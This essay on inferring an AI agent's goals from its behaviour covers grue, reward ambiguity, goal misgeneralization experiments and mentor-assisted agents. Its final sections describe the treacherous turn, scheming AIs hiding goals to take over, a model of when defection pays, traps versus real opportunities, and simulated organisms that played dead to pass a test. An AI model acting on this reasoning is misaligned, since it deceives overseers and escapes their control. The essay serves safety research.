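Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the choice of vocabulary affects even ordinary predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his example of a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time $t$ and found them all green. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. The same evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although an emerald first examined after $t$ can't fit both.

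In the corridor, a similar goal is "reach the coin if it lies to the right, otherwise the right end". It fits the record as well as the two plain goals do. Whether it is more complicated than they are depends on the words available. Let *coind* mean the coin when the left half of the corridor is empty and the right end when it isn't. Let *roin* mean the right end when the left half is empty and the coin when it isn't. If these are the basic words, "reach the coind" is short, and "reach the coin" becomes "reach the coind if the left half is empty, otherwise the roin". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the same reversal for emeralds, where the odd hypothesis is the simpler one once "grue" is a basic word.

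Moving the coin can't settle what the agent's goal is. If the agent turns left when the coin is at cell 0, its goal is not simply to go right. But it might want the coin except when the coin is at cell 3, or only for the first thousand episodes. Any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many such goals, so anyone who generalises from tests is already relying on a prior that makes these goals improbable.

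Ruling out every goal that contains a condition would go too far, because the best description of the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied contains one.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding words whose definitions mention a particular time or place. The definition of "grue" mentions $t$ if we start with "green" and "blue", but if we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", we have to mention $t$ to define "green". References to particular times can also be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

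Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so when two hypotheses have equally good records, Goodman favors the one whose words are better entrenched. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that facts about which words are entrenched are no more accessible than facts about which groupings matter in nature.

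Entrenchment is an especially weak guide to machines because it reflects human habits. "Yellow" is a well-entrenched word, but many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's gem-seeking agents probably relied on a single colour grid, and people have no everyday word for the things that appear in one.

### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that some properties are objectively more natural than others, regardless of which terms people have used in the past. He counts green as more natural than grue, and he uses this difference in naturalness to explain how people can have definite desires at all.

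Suppose an interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires fits everything they would do, whatever evidence they might receive. Lewis points out that it would fit equally well if we swapped the probabilities and values it assigns to two possible worlds in which the person gets the same evidence and behaves in the same way. The person might therefore want everything they never observe to be horrible and still behave the same way. Lewis rules out such interpretations with a presumption in favour of natural properties. For instance, he would presume that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. He regards this presumption as part of what it means to have a desire, rather than a psychological discovery that evidence could overturn.

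Lewis's presumption gives an observer in the corridor only limited help. Lewis applies it only to interpretations that fit everything the agent *would* do, including when the coin is at 0. The agent already has a disposition to go left or right there, but the observer doesn't know which. The presumption makes "reach the coind" a worse candidate, but it doesn't help the observer choose between the coin and the right end, because those two goals are about equally natural.

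### What the frog's eye tells the frog

The closest parallel in philosophy of mind is the *disjunction problem*. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that in its habitat these things are always flies. Something in the frog's brain responds when one passes, but this response could represent a fly or just a small dark moving thing. On a simple theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, the theory implies that the state represents "fly or pellet", so the frog has made no mistake. The same is true of anything else that triggers the state, so the theory can't account for error.

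Many philosophers have tried to settle the matter by asking what the state evolved to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts Jerry Fodor's objection that evolutionary history fits both descriptions equally well. If snapping at flies helped frogs survive, and flies were always small dark moving things, then snapping at small dark moving things helped them just as much.

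The usual reply is that natural selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so hearts evolved to pump. This reply works less well for the frog, because both properties of the fly mattered. The frog caught the fly because the fly was small, dark and moving, and benefited because the fly was food.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what a frog's internal state represents when it snaps at prey. Millikan says the state represents what had to be present for the frog's prey-catching system to do the frog any good. That was food, so on her view a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander says the state represents what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. The system can't detect nutrition, so it never evolved to respond to it. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark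 and moving, and that a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly.

The two approaches differ more sharply in a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski. A mutation lets some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, see red. They enjoy the sight, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state represents the absence of snorf, while on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski says that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

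Anyone who wants to predict what the kimu will do should think of them as seeking red. The CoinRun agent's goal could likewise be defined by what earned it reward in training or by what it responds to. Training rewarded the agent for getting the coin, so a theory like Millikan's would suggest that its goal is the coin and that it runs past the coin by mistake. This gives the designers a standard for judging the agent, but it would be a poor basis for predicting where the agent will run. A theory like Neander's would give better predictions, but only to someone who already knows what the network responds to.

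Daniel Dennett sees no problem if what the frog represents is indeterminate, which fits his intentional stance. If "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" lead to the same prediction about every pellet, there may be no further fact about which is right. The corridor is different, because whether the agent will turn left when the coin is at 0 has a definite answer that the observer hasn't seen.

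### Splitting behaviour into goals and mistakes

The corridor agent is good at getting what it wants, so its actions are evidence of its goal. People often act against their own goals, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that behaviour alone can't determine both, and argue that adding a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem.

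They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

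For example, take an agent that always walks straight to the coin, wherever the coin is. All five of these pairs explain it:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans as well as possible | 1 for the coin |
| Plans as badly as possible | −1 for the coin |
| Ignores the reward and follows $\pi$ | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that $\pi$ recommends |
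| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action that $\pi$ recommends |

In this example the observer already knows what the agent does with the coin on the left, so moving the coin would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's entire policy, and the ambiguity remains.

An observer might hope to dismiss the odd pairs as too complicated, but they are easy to describe. Any pair that explains $\pi$ also provides a way to compute it, by applying $p$ to $R$. From $\pi$, a few more instructions produce any of the last three pairs in the table. If $c$ is the length of those instructions, then for every pair that explains the policy,

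$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores the reward. This includes the shortest pair, so the agent that wants nothing is always within $c$ bits of the simplest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs.

A few bits can still matter under the prior $2^{-\ell}$. If the minus signs add 4 bits, the odds are 16 to 1 that the agent wants the coin rather than hates it. But some optimisation software minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and in a language designed for it, the ordinary pair might be the one that is 4 bits longer. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which all these operations are short. They acknowledge that in a contrived language the true pair could be the single character "0".

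They also conjecture that a pair most people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones. One reason they give is how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for separating preferences from mistakes.

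These reasons show that a reasonable pair is long, but not that it is longer than its rivals. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing what people want and how they plan. The argument might also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they could always start instead from an empty universe and a "law" that lists everything that happens, but most people don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

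How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so someone who knows the whole policy can predict the agent without choosing between them. A planner that just follows $\pi$ doesn't help someone who knows only part of the policy, because it gives them no way to fill in the rest. The choice matters most to someone who wants to help the agent. A helper who believes the agent wants the coin will bring it closer, while one who believes the agent hates the coin will take it away. The choice would also affect predictions if the agent became a better planner, since an agent that hated coins would start to avoid them.

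### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what agents tend to want or what counts as sensible planning. Behaviour can't provide them. People regularly agree about each other's desires and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Lewis's presumption that people want natural things is one example, and treating the corridor agent as competent is another.

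Machine learning researchers often assume that agents choose better actions more often, but with random errors. This assumption excludes an agent that plans as badly as possible, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake, because an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that they wanted the result. Someone who plans to save money every month and never does would seem not to want savings. A more flexible method starts from this assumption and then adjusts its model of the person's planning to fit their systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this method a promising first attempt.

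Other evidence can help, but it also needs interpreting. What people say about their goals is behaviour too, so an observer can explain it away by assuming a strange enough planner. Someone who knew how a brain or a network produces its actions might find one component that ranks outcomes and another that searches for ways to reach them. Calling the first component the agent's goal would still require an assumption about how goals work, though many people would accept that more easily than an assumption about what the goal is.

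### Which goal a learning process produces

When several goals fit an agent's behavior equally well, attributing the simplest one to the agent can be a reasonable convention, because a short description is easier to use and to check. This is easy to confuse with the question of which goal a learning process tends to produce. That question is about causes, and a goal is not more likely to result from training just because people can describe it in a few words.

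In some circumstances, though, simplicity is evidence about what training produces. Suppose a network consists of 1,000 on-off switches, and training picks at random from all the settings that earn full reward. The agent heads for the right end if 20 particular switches are set correctly, and for the coin if 23 others are. The remaining switches make no difference. About $2^{980}$ settings produce an agent that heads for the right end, and about $2^{977}$ produce one that heads for the coin, so training is about eight times as likely to produce the right-end agent. The prior $2^{-\ell}$ gives the correct odds here because each extra switch that has to be right halves the number of suitable settings.

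A goal's simplicity depends on how long its description is in the network's terms, not in English. "Reach the coin" is a short phrase, but a network that sees only pixels has to learn to detect coins, and the CoinRun agents could earn full reward without learning this. An observer who measures length in human vocabulary might give odds of 8 to 1 that the agents' goal is the coin, while someone who knows how the network processes images might give odds of 8 to 1 against it.

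Real training changes a network's weights step by step rather than choosing at random among all the settings that work, so the goal it reaches can depend on what the agent comes across early or often, as Langosco and colleagues suspected of their key-collecting agent. Sterkenburg notes that several recent papers suggest Solomonoff induction may help explain deep learning. To predict goals with it, researchers would also need to know in which language trained networks are simple, and they have begun to measure such biases directly.

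People can also estimate the odds without a theory of simplicity, by training many agents in the same way and testing each one with the coin on the left. If 450 out of 500 go left, a reasonable forecast is 9 to 1 that the next agent will too. This requires safely staging a situation in which the goals lead to different behavior, and people who can do that could also test the agent itself, so the count is most useful before the agent is trained. If nobody can stage the situation, people have to estimate the odds from other tasks where the learned goal is known, and argue that the same bias operates in the new task.

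## Can tests be built that separate the goals in advance?

An observer who can choose the agent's situations can create one that separates the goals rather than wait for one. One example is the agent whose choices between two detours showed that crossing a red cell is worth between −8 and −2 to it. Watching it make the same two choices again would never narrow this range, but building a 7-step detour would show whether the value is above or below −5. The observer could then choose the next detour to narrow the range further.

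### Building environments for the agent

Amin and Singh turned this kind of search into a general method. They assume that the experimenter knows the effects of every action, that the agent always acts optimally, and that its reward is fixed and depends only on the state. In the most favourable case, the experimenter can also make any action lead to any state.

The experimenter first finds the states the agent values most and least. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent choose, in each one, between staying and moving to the other. One experiment can compare many pairs at once and so eliminate half the candidates. With 1,024 states, ten experiments find the best state and ten more find the worst.

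In each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying for good and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose it prefers staying to a 50% chance of the best state, but prefers a 75% chance to staying. Its current state is then worth between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Each experiment halves the range for all the states at once, so ten experiments are enough to measure each state's value to within a thousandth. With $d$ states and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. Only the scale remains unknown, and it never affects what the agent does.

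Few experimenters have this much control. Someone who runs mazes can put up walls but can't make one step lead from a bottom corner to a top one. For a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule: choose the environment that would rule out the most possible rewards even if the agent responded in the least informative way. They prove that this method eliminates nearly as much as the best possible strategy, using a logarithmic factor more experiments.

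They tried the rule on simulated agents in 10×10 mazes. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 random mazes it averaged 0.97, a level the greedy rule reached after 16. Most of the improvement therefore came from using many different mazes.

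The simulated agents never made mistakes, and the method relies on this. It discards every reward that conflicts with even one observed choice, so a single wrong turn by a real mouse could eliminate the mouse's true reward. An experimenter whose subject makes mistakes would have to weigh each choice by its probability, as in the corridor calculation with a 1% error rate.

### When someone else sets the tasks

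*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a program that performs a series of tasks for a person. The person has lasting preferences, such as for courteous driving, that the program doesn't know. Each task adds a reward that the program does know, such as one for parking the car.

If the program can choose the tasks, it can use the known reward to measure how much the person values each state. It gives the person a choice between staying in a state and moving to a reference state worth 0. If staying earns a bonus of 0.5 and the person still leaves, the state is worth at most −0.5 to them. A single demonstration can test every state, each with its own bonus, so the number of demonstrations grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ regardless of how many states there are. The program doesn't have to find the best and worst states first, because the bonus already provides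 a scale.

The guarantee is weaker if the program doesn't choose the tasks. It then proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The program keeps a region of possible preferences and acts on the preferences at its centre, and each correction removes about half of the region. Amin and colleagues prove that the person has to correct the program at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ times, and that in the worst case any program makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes.

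The program may still never learn what the person wants. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while learning nothing about preferences that the task doesn't involve. The limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't determine when they will happen, so one could come after a million perfect repetitions, in the first task that is different.

The person also has to notice when a proposal falls short. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so when an engineer approves code with a hidden bug they would have wanted to know about.

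### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Designers who are still training an agent can use separating situations to influence which goal it learns, but they first have to find these situations, and they may not know what the proxy goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how the choice of training objective affects which goal the agent learns. They call each layout of a game a *level*. A level is *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy there can lose more than $C$ of the intended reward, and *non-distinguishing* if pursuing it loses nothing.

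Ordinary training optimizes for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Theorem 1 shows that if distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ of the mix, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. This policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If a share $\beta$ of levels in deployment are distinguishing, its average there is more than $\beta C$ below the best. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and its likelihood depends on the inductive bias of the training method.

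The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward. A second program, the *adversary*, looks at the agent's current policy $\pi$ and picks the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which its expected regret $G$ is highest. Training then aims for

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This objective is called *minimax expected regret*. Theorem 2 shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of those same levels. Because the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can act optimally in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

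In the corridor, an agent that always walks right has an average regret of only 0.001 if the coin is at position 0 in one episode out of a thousand, ignoring discounting. An adversary would put the coin there every time, raising the average regret to 1. The adversary needs evidence only that the agent could have done better, not that the agent is heading for the right-hand end.

An adversary that minimised the agent's reward would not work. It could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese, so that every policy gets zero reward and the agent has nothing to learn. The regret in such a maze is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret leaves it out. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to maximise their worst-case reward instead, the agents failed to perform capably in any levels.

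### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly how large that share had to be before ordinary training produced agents with the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
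|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% was enough to correct most of the failure, so the share that works in one game does not reliably predict the share needed in another.

The researchers tried two existing methods that approximate minimax regret. One stores 4,096 levels on which the agent's regret seems highest and reuses them in training. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of these levels, for example by moving a wall. Estimating regret requires the best possible reward in each level. In practice, both methods can use the highest reward the agent has earned there instead. The researchers compared this estimate with an exact calculation, which was feasible because the mazes were small.

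With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the training levels distinguished the goals, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did so. Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training in the two cheese games.

In keys and chests, however, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent was unlikely to earn a high reward by chance, and its best past reward was a poor guide to the highest reward possible. The estimated regret was therefore too low in levels where the agent was collecting useless keys, and the adversary neglected those levels. Copying levels then became a disadvantage for ACCEL, because it used the same biased estimates to choose which levels to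 copy.

Theorem 2 also covers only levels that the adversary can choose. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but never moved the cheese out of the corner. If the initial training mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could not create any, and the agents learned the proxy. When the researchers added edits that could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented this failure even when the initial mix had no distinguishing levels. So designers don't have to know the proxy, but they have to let the search vary whatever separates it from the intended goal. A designer who never thought of moving the cheese could run the search, find almost no regret, and wrongly conclude that the agent was safe to use.

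The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If an engineer always approves programs with a certain timing bug, even ordinary training rewards the agent for agreeing, as Friedl and colleagues showed. An adversary would make this worse by concentrating training on those programs, because an honest agent has high regret on them according to the engineer's labels.

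### Predictors that fit the data and disagree elsewhere

Another approach is to look for situations in which several good explanations of the data disagree. *CAL*, a 1994 algorithm, does this for labelled examples. As *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes it, CAL requests a label only where the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree. With the two goals in the corridor, it would skip a coin at 10 and request a label for the first coin on the left. That one label would be enough to separate the goals, though CAL might have to look through a thousand cases before finding one where they disagree.

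CAL needs hypotheses to compare, and a trained network provides only one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network to produce several. In their example, every training photo shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a network can get all the labels right using only the background. They give the network two or more outputs, called *heads*, and train each head to label these photos correctly. They also train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled photos from the setting where people will use the network.

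Training the heads to make independent predictions works better than rewarding them for disagreeing. If the unlabelled photos show cows and camels equally often on grass and sand, a head that looks at the animal and a head that looks at the background agree on half of them. A head that always contradicts the animal head would agree with it on none, but it would be using the same feature in reverse. A person then labels a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow on sand, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

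Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of birds. In the training photos, waterbirds were always on water and landbirds always on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the head they selected was right 82.4% of the time, while two networks trained separately and combined reached only 34.8%. Lee and colleagues explain that separately trained networks tend to rely on the same simple features, so training more of them doesn't produce real alternatives. The method did less well on photos of faces. Its accuracy in the worst group was 55.0%, against 81.1% for another method tuned with labels for each group.

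Someone testing an existing agent could use such heads to find situations to test it in, though the agent's own rule might not be among the rules the heads learn. Training the heads also requires unlabelled examples in which one feature appears without the other. If every unlabelled cow is on grass, two heads that fit the training photos must also agree on the unlabelled ones. Somebody must therefore have collected a photo of a cow on sand, even if nobody realised it mattered.

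### Agents that ask for help

If designers can't find the separating situations beforehand, they can try to make the agent stop and ask for help when it meets one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this with CoinRun agents that could ask a mentor, a second agent trained on randomly placed coins, to take over. Agents that asked when they were uncertain did so too late, mostly at the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as asking when an image looked unusual. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor more often takes over before the agent has missed the coin.

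The researchers showed that better timing was possible by training a separate controller on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. A controller given the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present than without it, and mostly near ledges. Both controllers did far better than the other methods, but designers who already had the test levels could train the agent on them instead.

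*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found the problem in a wider range of tasks. It compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over to an expert, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all did substantially worse than a controller trained on the test conditions. To choose among candidates without an expert, the study used the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent needing help. This requires some idea of how badly the real agent will do in the new environment.

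Uncertainty is a poor signal here because an agent with the wrong goal can be confident. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a model given two features, one that determines the correct label and another that usually matches it. If the model has learned to use the second feature, it can be highly confident and wrong where the two conflict, so selecting cases to label by uncertainty would miss these. Lee's method avoids this problem because two heads that rely on different features can both be confident about such a case and still disagree.

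### Situations that nobody can stage

All the experiments so far let the researchers start again after a failure. If an agent ignores the cheese, they can reset the maze. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error in learning theory likewise assumes that no single mistake is catastrophic.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case where this assumption fails, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it's too late to choose again.

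Testing an agent's goal in an irreversible situation has the same difficulty. With a 10% chance of the wrong goal and 10,000 coins at stake, testing the agent in the real situation costs 1,000 coins on average, the same as using it there without a test. The test may still be worth it if the situation will come up a hundred times and the owner can survive the first loss, because it could prevent the other 99 losses. If the situation comes up only once, or the owner can't survive the first loss, the result comes too late to be useful.

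Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can learn safely in such environments if it can ask for help from a mentor who knows what to do. Over time, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero. The agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations, so the proof assumes that the distance between situations can be measured and that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to nearby ones. The measure has to reflect what matters for the agent's choice. A CoinRun image with the coin in the middle differs from a familiar one by only a few pixels, which may be why the method that looked for unusual raw images did little better than the methods based on the agent's uncertainty.

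The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n = 10$, the bound on the average shortfall per step is proportional to $T^{-1/22}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes $10^{22}$ times as many steps. An agent might do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

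Often the only remaining option is a harmless copy of the situation, such as a simulator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that designers can already train agents in a wide range of simulated situations. Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real situations that its designers did not simulate. Even a good copy differs from the original in at least one way, because the harm isn't real. This doesn't matter for an agent that simply wants the coin or the right-hand end, since it will do the same in both. But an agent might want the coin only while little is at stake. A test with a coin worth 1 can't reveal this, and a test with a pretend coin worth 1,000 reveals it only if the agent believes the coin is real.

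## Does the treacherous turn make good behaviour worthless as evidence?

An agent that knew what its tests were for could pass them on purpose. In CoinRun, the designers happened to choose levels that hid the difference between two goals. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes an agent that deliberately hides such a difference.

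In Bostrom's story, AI systems drive trucks and fly military drones. They cause some accidents at first, but fewer as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. It behaves well, and behaves better the more intelligent they make it, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it begins to pursue its own goal without warning. He calls this the *treacherous turn*.

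In another passage of the book, which Muehlhauser (2021) quotes in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Bostrom explains why the sandbox tests didn't help. An AI with a goal that its designers would reject has reason to behave well in the sandbox, because they will keep it there if it reveals the goal, and it can do much more for its goal once they let it out. A friendly AI also has reason to behave well, so good behaviour in the sandbox can't distinguish the two. The unfriendly AI will reveal itself only when people can no longer stop it.

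### What the agent would need

The argument applies only to an agent with a lasting goal, an understanding of its overseers and something to gain from waiting. An agent that cares only about the coin in this episode has no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later episode. The CoinRun network, which has no memory, could not have understood that anyone was judging it.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines *schemers*, AI systems that would do well in training in order to gain power later. He thinks systems that work in the real world and have access to information about themselves will probably come to understand how people train them. He is less sure that their goals will extend beyond the current episode, or that waiting will help them achieve those goals.

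An agent with a bad goal has reason to behave well until it can act on that goal, because people who discover the goal will remove it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as self-defeating for an AI to reveal such a goal while humans still control its use, modification and shutdown. But good behaviour may not protect the goal either, because training keeps adjusting the agent. The agent therefore has to consider whether it will still have the goal when its chance comes. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly alters his brain to make him a better stacker. He might end up caring about bricks, or at least about different charities.

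The agent may also never get the chance to take over. Carlsmith points out that if GPT-6 is too weak to take over but GPT-8 will be strong enough, GPT-6 has to influence GPT-7's goals so that GPT-7 can influence GPT-8's. This would be less of an obstacle if successive systems had similar goals anyway, or could agree to share power after a takeover.

Some of Bostrom's variants need less than this. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might at first have no better method than giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its early behaviour was not a pretence, and its goal never changed. It discovered an action it had not known about, much as the tree-chopping agent became able to clear the forest. In another variant, an AI deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way. Its engineers shut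 it down, believe they have learned something, and put more trust in the next system, which has a similar goal.

### A threshold for defection

A small model shows which records would be informative. Suppose an agent has a hidden goal, and that by the standard of this goal continued cooperation is worth 20, successful defection is worth 100, and failed defection is worth 0 because people shut the agent down. If the chance of success is $p$, defecting is worth $100p$ on average. The agent therefore defects only when

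$$100p > 20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 0.2.$$

Now suppose that the agent's chance of success never passed 0.05 in any episode the observer has seen. Defecting was never worth more than 5, so the agent cooperated every time. An agent with the intended goal would have done the same, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer who began at 9 to 1 for the intended goal is still at 9 to 1 after a million episodes.

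The two goals lead to different behaviour only when $p$ is above 0.2. These situations also matter most, because people can't undo a successful defection. Moving the coin in CoinRun carried no such risk. If the observer here tested the agent by giving it a real 50% chance of success, an agent with the hidden goal would defect and succeed half the time. At odds of 9 to 1 against the hidden goal, the test would have a 5% chance of causing disaster.

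The agent's choice, though, depends on how likely it thinks defection is to succeed. An observer could stage a harmless opportunity that looked 90% likely to succeed. An agent that took it for real would value defection at 90, defect and reveal itself. If it thought there was an 80% chance of a trap, it would put its chance of success at only $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and go on cooperating. The observer would then learn nothing from the test, but the same suspicion would keep the agent from using a real opportunity that looked the same. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities harder to tell from traps for this sort of reason. The protection lasts only until the agent learns to tell them apart.

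The threshold also depends on what the agent expects from waiting. Suppose the 20 comes entirely from a later attempt. If the agent sees a 25% chance that its goal will survive until then and an 80% chance that the attempt would succeed, waiting is worth $0.25 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 20$. If its developers are about to retrain it and its goal has only a 5% chance of surviving, waiting is worth 4 and the threshold falls to 0.04. That agent would have defected when its chance of success reached 0.05, so a clean record is evidence against an agent being of this kind. Carlsmith's doubts about waiting therefore make good behaviour more informative, because an agent that expects to lose its goal has less reason to wait.

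Asking the agent about its intentions has the same problem as watching it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a web essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an AI's promise to a used-car salesman's assurance. A working car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is 8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. Honest and dishonest salesmen both say the car works, so their assurance doesn't change the odds. The essay adds that a salesman may be honest with mechanics and dishonest with everyone else. An agent could similarly be truthful about whatever its overseers can check.

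### Agents that slip

The agent in this model never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent with a hidden goal slips about once in 1,000 episodes, perhaps by taking an opportunity it has misjudged or by saying something inconsistent. The probability that it would stay clean for 3,000 episodes is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

If the observer never mistakes an innocent error for a slip, an honest agent is certain to have a clean record. Such a record is then about 20 times as probable for an honest agent as for this one, and it raises odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty to about 180 to 1.

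However, a clean record is evidence only against agents that slip. Suppose the observer gives 90% probability to the intended goal, 5% to a hidden goal in an agent that slips at this rate, and 5% to a hidden goal in an agent that never slips. After 3,000 clean episodes, the odds for the intended goal have risen from 9 to 1 to about 17 to 1. More clean episodes can never raise them above 18 to 1, because a hidden-goal agent that never slips is just as likely to produce a clean record as an agent with the intended goal.

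The observer also has to notice the slips. If half of them go unseen, the clumsy agent has a 22% chance of appearing clean for 3,000 episodes, and a clean record favours the honest agent over the clumsy one by only about 4.5 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the agent is equally likely to slip in every episode. If an agent would slip only on a subject that has never come up, a clean record doesn't make such an agent any less likely. Watching for slips also doesn't help detect the AI that wants to please its sponsor, because it has nothing to hide until it thinks of the electrodes.

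### Organisms that played dead

Behaviour can also differ between tests and ordinary conditions without any planning. Muehlhauser describes a case from about twenty years before he wrote, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after every mutation the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

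The speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves, so they appeared dead. Outside the test they copied themselves as fast as they could.

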